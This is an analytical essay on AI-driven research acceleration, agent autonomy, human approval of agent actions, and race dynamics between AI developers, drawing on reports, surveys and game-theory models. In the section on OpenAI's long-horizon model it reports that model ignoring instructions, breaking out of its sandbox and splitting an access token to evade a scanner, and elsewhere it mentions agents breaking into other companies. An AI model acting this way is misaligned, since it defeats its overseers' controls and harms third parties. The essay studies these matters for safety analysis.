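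Researchers compete for compute and need it for their own experiments, so 30% is a lot to give up. Suppose a team's output is proportional to its compute. A researcher who would take 70% of the compute with agents over 100% without them must believe that agents make each remaining chip at least 43% more productive (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The same calculation for headcount gives a gain of at least 67% per remaining colleague. If the last few chips or colleagues contribute less than the first, smaller gains would justify the trade.

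The answers were hypothetical, however, and researchers might answer differently if they actually had to give up colleagues or compute for their own experiments. They may also misjudge how much agents help them. METR (2026) raised this problem in May when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of the company's own staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people what they would accept to give up their AI tools and what they actually spent on them. It also distinguished speed from value, since someone can finish a task sooner without producing anything more valuable to their team.

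OpenAI's figures on use are less open to this objection, because they record what people did. They show that OpenAI was willing to supply this much inference to its staff in October. When it restricted work on its newest model in August, researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models rather than leave it idle. But not every run was necessarily worth its price, since a researcher who can start an agent without paying for it has a reason to use one even for trivial work.

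Together, the survey and the usage figures are good evidence that people inside a leading developer want to devote compute to agents. They are weaker evidence of how much compute the company would commit, because executives divide it between research and sales and can refuse a tradeoff that a research team would gladly accept.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic published comparable figures on 17 September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the combined staff of the leading AI companies. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out.

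The company also introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does everything from finding a problem to putting a tested solution into use. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An engineer who asks Claude to write one function after another is working at AL3, while one who asks it to find out why a training run has slowed down and fix it, and only looks over the result, is working at AL4.

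By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The index will be wrong if the models misjudge how much help Claude had, and a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own role. The cut-off between levels may also exaggerate the change. A task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it counts fully toward the 26%, even though the engineer's work may barely change. The rise is large enough that some real change seems likely, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful in six months.

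Some of the compute used by research agents goes to safety work. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and about 12% of the compute it used for AI-driven research. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a model. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. Automated research might therefore make models safer as well as more capable, if developers assign it that work. But a misaligned model doing safety research would be working on the tools people use to detect its misalignment.

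### Whether the loop feeds itself

All of these figures describe effort or individual tasks. To find out whether AI is speeding up progress as a whole, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On an index that combines scores on many tests, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR considered a wider range, 1.3 to 3, plausible.

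METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the 12-fold figure were right, the company could be progressing less than twice as fast, as the ten-week project shows.

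The main number is also open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR's figure is also higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that a company document gave for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. In a July note, METR (2026) had also warned that accounts of AI's contribution to research tend to favour its successes.

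Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

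The result still surprised some close observers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, now at METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's official position was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

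A company can speed up its research with AI without having a loop that feeds itself. Suppose that one improvement to a model helps researchers find a second improvement r times as large, which leads to a third in the same proportion. Starting from an improvement of size 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

When r is 0.5, the company ends up with twice the original improvement and then needs people or new chips for the next one. When r is 1 or more, each improvement is at least as large as the one before, and progress can continue without new human ideas until something else runs short.

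Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself, meaning that r was below 1 in this example. METR's later finding is compatible with that, since research could double in speed even if each improvement led to a smaller one. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

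A developer can profit from research agents long before r reaches 1. In the earlier example, the developer had to raise its prices by 5.3% to recover the $2.5 billion in sales it gave up. If r were 0.5, a first improvement worth half that increase would be enough, as long as the later improvements arrived within the year.

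## Autonomy: why people stop approving each action

A researcher who runs 16 agents at once, as some at OpenAI do, cannot read and approve every command. A developer that wants the work of all those agents therefore has a reason to let them act without approval, even if it trusts them no more than before.

### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" covers at least three things: how long an agent works before a human checks its work, what it is allowed to access or change, and who sets its goals. A company can give an agent more autonomy in any one of these respects without changing the other two.

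Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, leaves research agents running overnight to improve scores on its tests, and engineers review the finished changes in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent that runs all night goes unwatched for longer than one that runs for an hour, though both may have the same access and target.

A company can expand an agent's permissions without lengthening its task or changing its purpose, for example by giving a billing agent control of the whole cloud account when it only needs to read the bills. Something similar nearly happened at Anthropic when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

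An engineer can give an agent a specific goal, such as fixing a particular bug, or let it read the bug reports and decide what most needs fixing. Either way, the agent can have the same limits, such as an hour to work and permission to propose a change but not to publish it. The person who types the request is never the only one who shapes the goal. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a business can adjust its prompts and workflows but cannot undo the values that the vendor trained into the model.

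A single scale of autonomy tends to hide these differences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rates agents from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. HubSpot's Breeze agents reach L5 when a change in a customer database triggers them, but they mostly act on a company's internal records. Perplexity's Comet, rated L4 to L5, acts on the open web. OpenAI's research agents work for hours on ideas that mostly come from people.

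Approving each action takes time, which mainly encourages people to let agents work unwatched for longer. It also encourages them to grant wider permissions, because an agent without the access it needs has to stop and ask.

### What an approval costs

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, and a person whose time costs $120 an hour needs 20 seconds to approve each one. Approvals then take about 33 minutes of that person's time for every hour the agent runs. They cost about $67 an hour, or 67 cents each.

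Suppose also that one action in 50,000 does harm and that approval would catch all of it. To prevent one harmful action, the company has to pay for 50,000 approvals, which cost about $33,000. If a typical harmful action costs the company less than that, it saves money by skipping approval. In general, the break-even cost of a harmful action is

c ÷ (p × q),

where c is the cost of one approval, p is the chance that an action does harm, and q is the share of harmful actions that the approver catches.

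This calculation excludes harm to outsiders. If a harmful action costs the company $20,000 and other people $500,000, the company still gains about $13,000 by skipping approval, unless the law makes it pay for their losses.

The $67 doesn't include the time an agent spends waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that users can't start a large task and walk away when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks before every command and file change. At 33 minutes of approvals per agent per hour, one person could not keep up with even two agents, and 16 agents would need about nine people approving actions full time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) also describes approval as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

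A company can avoid most of this cost by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API. At that rate, the agent in the example would need less than one approval an hour, at a cost of about 53 cents. If all the harmful actions were irreversible, approval would pay for itself whenever a harmful action cost the company more than about $270.

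So the company has good reason to stop approving routine commands, but little reason to stop approving payments or deletions. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that already ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. But this requires someone to recognise the dangerous actions in advance, and a series of steps can do harm even if each one looks routine.

### What users do when an agent asks

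Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, and partly to users changing a default they found too cautious. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

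Claude Code worked unsupervised for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that it came partly from users giving Claude more autonomy and not only from better models.

Experienced users also interrupt more, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but The Decoder, citing the same figures, reports that they don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another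 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly watching whether the work was going well, and might not step in if an agent did its job while also doing something else.

People still intervene in long tasks, as OpenAI's September figures showed. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the need for help may be shrinking. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

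Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself mean that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do use their judgement on substantial decisions. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

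To test whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

If approval catches 13.6% of harmful actions instead of all of them, a harmful action has to cost about $245,000, rather than $33,000, before approval pays for itself. If approval catches 5%, the figure is about $667,000. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers stopped only six that it would have let through. For a company that already has such a check, adding human approval would pay for itself only if a harmful action cost nearly $6 million or more.

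The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were not working on their own code and nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode, which replaces permission requests with the automatic check, ship about 25% more code changes. However, more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Still, two Anthropic staff told Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. In August the company began making it the default for new sessions on several plans.

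### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A company that stops approving an agent's every command can still check the finished work. In software, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code, and a colleague reads it before it is added. This takes far fewer decisions than approving every command, but agents can still submit more changes than people can review.

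*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

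The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than they had before AI wrote most of them, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold, judging by the figures. When He and colleagues compared work by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. A shortage of reviewers therefore seems to explain the decline in the share reviewed better than any special trust in AI-written code.

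The company saw little sign of damage. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A manager who looked only at these measures would see twice the output with no obvious drop in quality, and would have little reason to hire more reviewers.

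These results come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound. They also estimate that AI made each developer only about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, so AI may not account for the whole doubling.

Other evidence points in a similar direction, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, people who run fleets of agents had another human review less than 30% of their pull requests, compared with about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI. But the same people had only about 50% of their pull requests reviewed in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the gap has another cause. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*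 (2026) suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests.

### Whether checking stays expensive

According to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the same thing will happen across the economy, because doing work is getting cheaper faster than checking it. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (compute × knowledge)

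cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Complexity is roughly how many hard-to-measure things a good result depends on. The feedback delay is how long a mistake takes to show up. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Experts can often foresee mistakes, but they also charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a colleague for three times the wage, checking costs more.

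More compute lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying the result. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $160 if an agent does it. Checking the agent's work would cost another $60, and the company will spend at most $50 on checking. For now, the company uses a person. If its compute grows fourfold, the agent's cost falls to $40, and the company gives the task to the agent without checking the result. Catalini and colleagues call such tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They consider it "privately rational" for a company to use agents there because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

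The model's measure of the danger is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to check. This gap can mislead because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both were 60%, the gap would be zero, but if humans could afford to check only half of what the agents did, 30% of all tasks would go unchecked. The model also includes the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, which avoids the problem.

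The argument is weakest where a machine can do the checking. A formal proof is a mathematical argument written so that a program can verify every step, which takes none of an expert's time, however long an agent spent finding the proof. A human still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. In software, a programmer can write a test once and run it on thousands of changes. Better chips make both these checks and the agents cheaper to run. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, so tests are available for a large part of what agents do now. Catalini and colleagues expect better tools to help people check more, but warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same mistakes.

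Another limit of tests and proofs is that they establish whether the result is right but reveal little about what else the agent did to get it. This matters more when the agent is misaligned. A program can pass every test even though the agent that wrote it also copied a password to an outside server.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from the summer of 2026, describes a case in which an internal model achieved a good result but did not behave well. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one evaluation, it was given a public benchmark task, which was to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement that later record-breaking entries built on.

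The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It instead followed the benchmark's rules, which called for a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked this, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

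On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner stopped it after spotting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. Even a careful person approving one command at a time might well have allowed all of them.

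OpenAI reports that it withdrew the model from internal use and turned the incidents into new tests. It says it restored limited access after training the model to remember its instructions over longer runs and adding a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for a person to review. According to the company, when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also reports that by 20 July, several weeks after the model's return, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

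The episode is evidence that developers do not always increase autonomy. OpenAI stopped using an unusually capable model for a time because of how it behaved. The persistence that made the model useful had also led it to escape its sandbox. When OpenAI resumed using the model, it did not go back to approving each action, but let the model work unsupervised for long periods under a different kind of check.

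### What developers disclose

A business deciding whether to skip approval needs some idea of how often an agent does harm, and developers publish little that would help. Staufer and colleagues looked for public answers to eight safety questions about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, and found no information for 135 of the 240 answers. Developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them once they were running.

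A company may run tests that it doesn't publish. The largest developers disclosed the most, and Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight questions. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of the models themselves. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, and only four of the 30 had a published safety report on the agent as a whole. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, including those doing research on the next models.

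Without published figures, users have to rely on their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the agent in the earlier example works 40 hours a week and does harm once in 50,000 actions. A user who let it act without approval would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing no harm in the first two months, and could reasonably conclude that approvals had been a waste of time.

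## Competition: whether a company would proceed with a model it does not trust

According to premise 2 of the takeover argument, developers would give copies, compute and autonomy to a model they have not shown to be aligned. Some would do so because they had seen nothing go wrong. But even a company with serious doubts might go ahead, since people often hand work to others whose aims differ from their own. For example, someone may hire a financial adviser who charges more than they would like and still come out ahead if the advice is good enough.

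### Delegating to an agent with different aims

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to delegate to an agent one does not trust. The person delegating is unsure of three things: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its aims are to hers, and what it can do that she cannot (its "reach").

In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She gets whatever is inside, or nothing if she leaves the box shut. The average is 2, so if she decides for herself, she opens it. Bob knows more because he has seen one of the two values that are not in the box. But his aims differ from hers, so he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which.

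If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box shut only after ruling out the 8, since the remaining values, −5 and 3, average −1. Alice would then get 2.33 on average. With Bob's actual aims, she gets 1.92. His knowledge raises her average by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

If Bob's values differ from Alice's by only 0.5 in either direction, he is still misaligned, but he always makes the same decision about this box as an aligned Bob would. Alice gets 2.33 and should delegate.

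But she should not promise to let Bob decide about every box that anyone might bring. Someone could eventually bring a box that certainly holds −0.25. If Bob values opening boxes 0.5 more than she does, he will open it and she will lose. If their aims differed less, a box could still harm her, but it would have to hold a smaller loss.

Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. Alice should keep a decision for herself if it is between two actions that she and Bob would rank in opposite orders even after she learned exactly what he believes and wants. Delegating every possible decision would include any such choice, so it is rational only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. Delegating a particular task is rational if the decisions on which they disagree are rare or do little harm compared with what the agent's skill adds.

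A developer can therefore have good reason to give a debugging job to a model it does not trust. The case can be stronger when the agent is able to run thousands of experiments, because this makes projects possible that the staff could never attempt. However, that reach can also let the agent take far more harmful actions than any the staff could have taken.

Many small delegations can add up to a general one. A company might let agents fix bugs, then run experiments, then choose the experiments, then monitor other agents. Each step could look worthwhile on its own, even to managers who would have refused all of them together at the start. Managers could learn from experience how well the agents serve the company, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

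If six more months of testing would settle whether a model was safe, a company with no rivals could wait and earn its money six months later, but a company with a rival might lose the market in that time.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses caution or speed. Speed means putting a new model to work before there is good evidence that it is safe. If only one company is fast, it wins 80% of the time. Otherwise the odds are even. Each fast company adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs both companies D. A company's expected payoff is then:

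| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 50 | 20 − 0.1D |
| Company is fast | 80 − 0.1D | 50 − 0.2D |

If the rival is cautious, speed raises the company's expected winnings from 50 to 80 and adds an expected loss of 0.1D. Speed is better if

80 − 0.1D > 50, or D < 300.

If the rival is fast, the company already faces an expected loss of 0.1D from the rival's model. Speed raises its winnings from 20 to 50 and adds another 0.1D, so speed is better if

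50 − 0.2D > 20 − 0.1D, which again means D < 300.

When D is below 300, each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. But if both are fast, they get 50 − 0.2D each, which is less than the 50 each would get if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 200, for example, a company that speeds up alone gets 60 instead of 50 and leaves its rival with nothing. The rival then speeds up too, and both end up with 10.

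When D is above 300, each company does better by being cautious, whatever its rival does. If D is 400, for example, a company that speeds up alone gets only 40, and neither company has a reason to speed up.

The size of a real D depends on whose losses the company counts. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth about as much as the prize, they can lose about 100, well below 300, so a company that cared only about their money would choose speed. A company would choose caution only if its managers also counted other losses, such as harm to the public or their own deaths, or if the law made the company pay for those losses and it had the money.

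### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, and its only choice is a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, so it can raise its score by giving up safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI works as planned and does not cause a disaster.

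Armstrong and colleagues use the word enmity, or e, for how much a team minds losing to another, and they assume that it is the same for every team. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If nobody knows how able any team is, each team chooses the safety level

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or full safety if the result is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely, because each then chooses full safety.

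When enmity is 1 in this model, a team gains nothing from avoiding a disaster if a rival then wins, so it gives up safety whenever doing so raises its chance of winning enough. In the two-company example, by contrast, a disaster is worse than losing, and if it is bad enough, the companies stop racing.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with the same μ and e can see each other's ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead, so its safety depends on the size of its lead.

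*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explained that firms suffer from a disaster whether or not they race, so they may as well try to win. The same thing happens in the two-company example when D is between 250 and 300. If D is 260, two fast companies each expect to lose 2. A company that turned cautious while its rival stayed fast would expect to lose 6, and one that gave up on the prize would expect to lose 26.

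Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources raise the risk when there are many firms, but can lower it when there are few, because each firm also has more to spend on safety. More chips therefore don't by themselves make a developer reckless, and limiting chips could increase the risk in a market with few competitors.

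### What one company's restraint achieves

In the two-company example, if one company slows down while its rival stays fast, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 10%, which makes everyone safer. But if D is 200, the slower company's own expected payoff falls from 10 to 0.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would achieve with three companies. It models the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies put half their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the others reduce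 their share of compute for research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that binds all three lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%.

Gan also calculated how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. Companies under a common rule accept a month's delay if it lowers that total by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for being paid a month later. A company in a race demands

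N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds and π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With three companies, this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 points, or 33 times as much.

The difference has two causes. First, each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the rest falls on its rivals, an effect economists call an externality. The second cause is larger and accounts for 7.5 points. A company that is early takes the prize from a rival, which is worth a lot to the company but nothing to the industry as a whole.

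These numbers illustrate the argument and do not measure the danger. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing company would accept a month's delay for only 1.7 points. Gan also set the strength of competition to make racing companies spend half their compute on research, so the model cannot show that real competition is that strong. Finally, the companies in the model gain nothing from serving customers in the meantime. Real developers earn their revenue that way and could sell the compute they took away from research.

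### When companies slow down without a rule

Restraint is easier when firms choose repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms also make restraint easier.

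This works only if the firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can keep a new model secret for longer, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Developers do keep new models to themselves. METR found, for example, that Anthropic's recent gains came from unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, because the teams in their analysis choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react seems closer to the position of companies that release models every few months, though a company that discovers a rival's secret lead may have little time to respond.

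The result also depends on whose model can cause a disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that only the winner's AI matters, since the first superintelligent system could defeat or prevent any other. Applied to the two-company example, this means that two fast companies create a 10% chance of disaster between them, not 20%. One fast company creates an 8% chance, because it wins 80% of the time. Against a cautious rival, speed is then better if

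80 − 0.08D > 50, or D < 375.

Against a fast rival, the company adds only two percentage points of risk by speeding up, so speed is better if

50 − 0.1D > 20 − 0.08D, or D < 1,500.

When D is between 375 and 1,500, each company does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two companies in this position could keep an agreement to be cautious even without penalties for breaking it, as long as each could check that the other was complying. By the essay's calculation, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make such an agreement stable if the catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

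The assumption is doubtful for companies that use powerful models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, although OpenAI had not won any race. The damage was far from catastrophic, but it came from a model still under evaluation. If any developer's model can do serious harm before anyone wins the race, each company that moves fast adds its own risk, as in the original example.

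Small changes to the example have large effects on how bad a disaster must be before the companies choose caution:

| Assumption | Speed is better when D is |
|---|---|
| Original example | below 300 |
| A lone fast company wins 55% of the time, not 80% | below 50 |
| Each company must also pay for the harm it does to its rival | below 150 |
| The companies split the prize equally, whoever wins | never |
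| Each fast company adds a 1% chance of disaster, not 10% | below 3,000 |
| Only the winner's model can cause a disaster | below 375 against a cautious rival, below 1,500 against a fast one |

The race depends mostly on how much of the prize goes to the company that arrives first. If customers could easily switch to a slightly later model, a company would gain much less from speed. The race also depends on the decision-makers believing the danger is small, and they may disagree about it. If D is 1,000, a company that expects speed to add a 10% risk will be cautious, while a rival that expects 1% will be fast. The more confident company then sets the pace, even if its estimate is wrong.

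Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may instead wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. Waiting seems more likely with customer products, whose failures everyone can see, than with research agents inside a company. A company's position in the race may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The participants had much less to lose than a company does, so this is only weak evidence about developers.

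### What companies did under pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for premise 2, because a developer known for its concern about safety made its caution depend on how close its rivals were. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way. But the change does not mean Anthropic will deploy any model regardless of risk, and it can still restrict a particular model without pausing all development.

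By June, Anthropic was calling for a pause mechanism that would bind everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the company as the first leading developer to ask explicitly for one that is globally coordinated.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

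OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). He notes that xAI was conspicuously absent. The percentages are small, but the signatories included many of the people who run research at these companies.

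The letter was easier to sign because it called for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, welcomed the admission that society might need more time, but complained that the wording played down the chance that AI would destroy civilisation.

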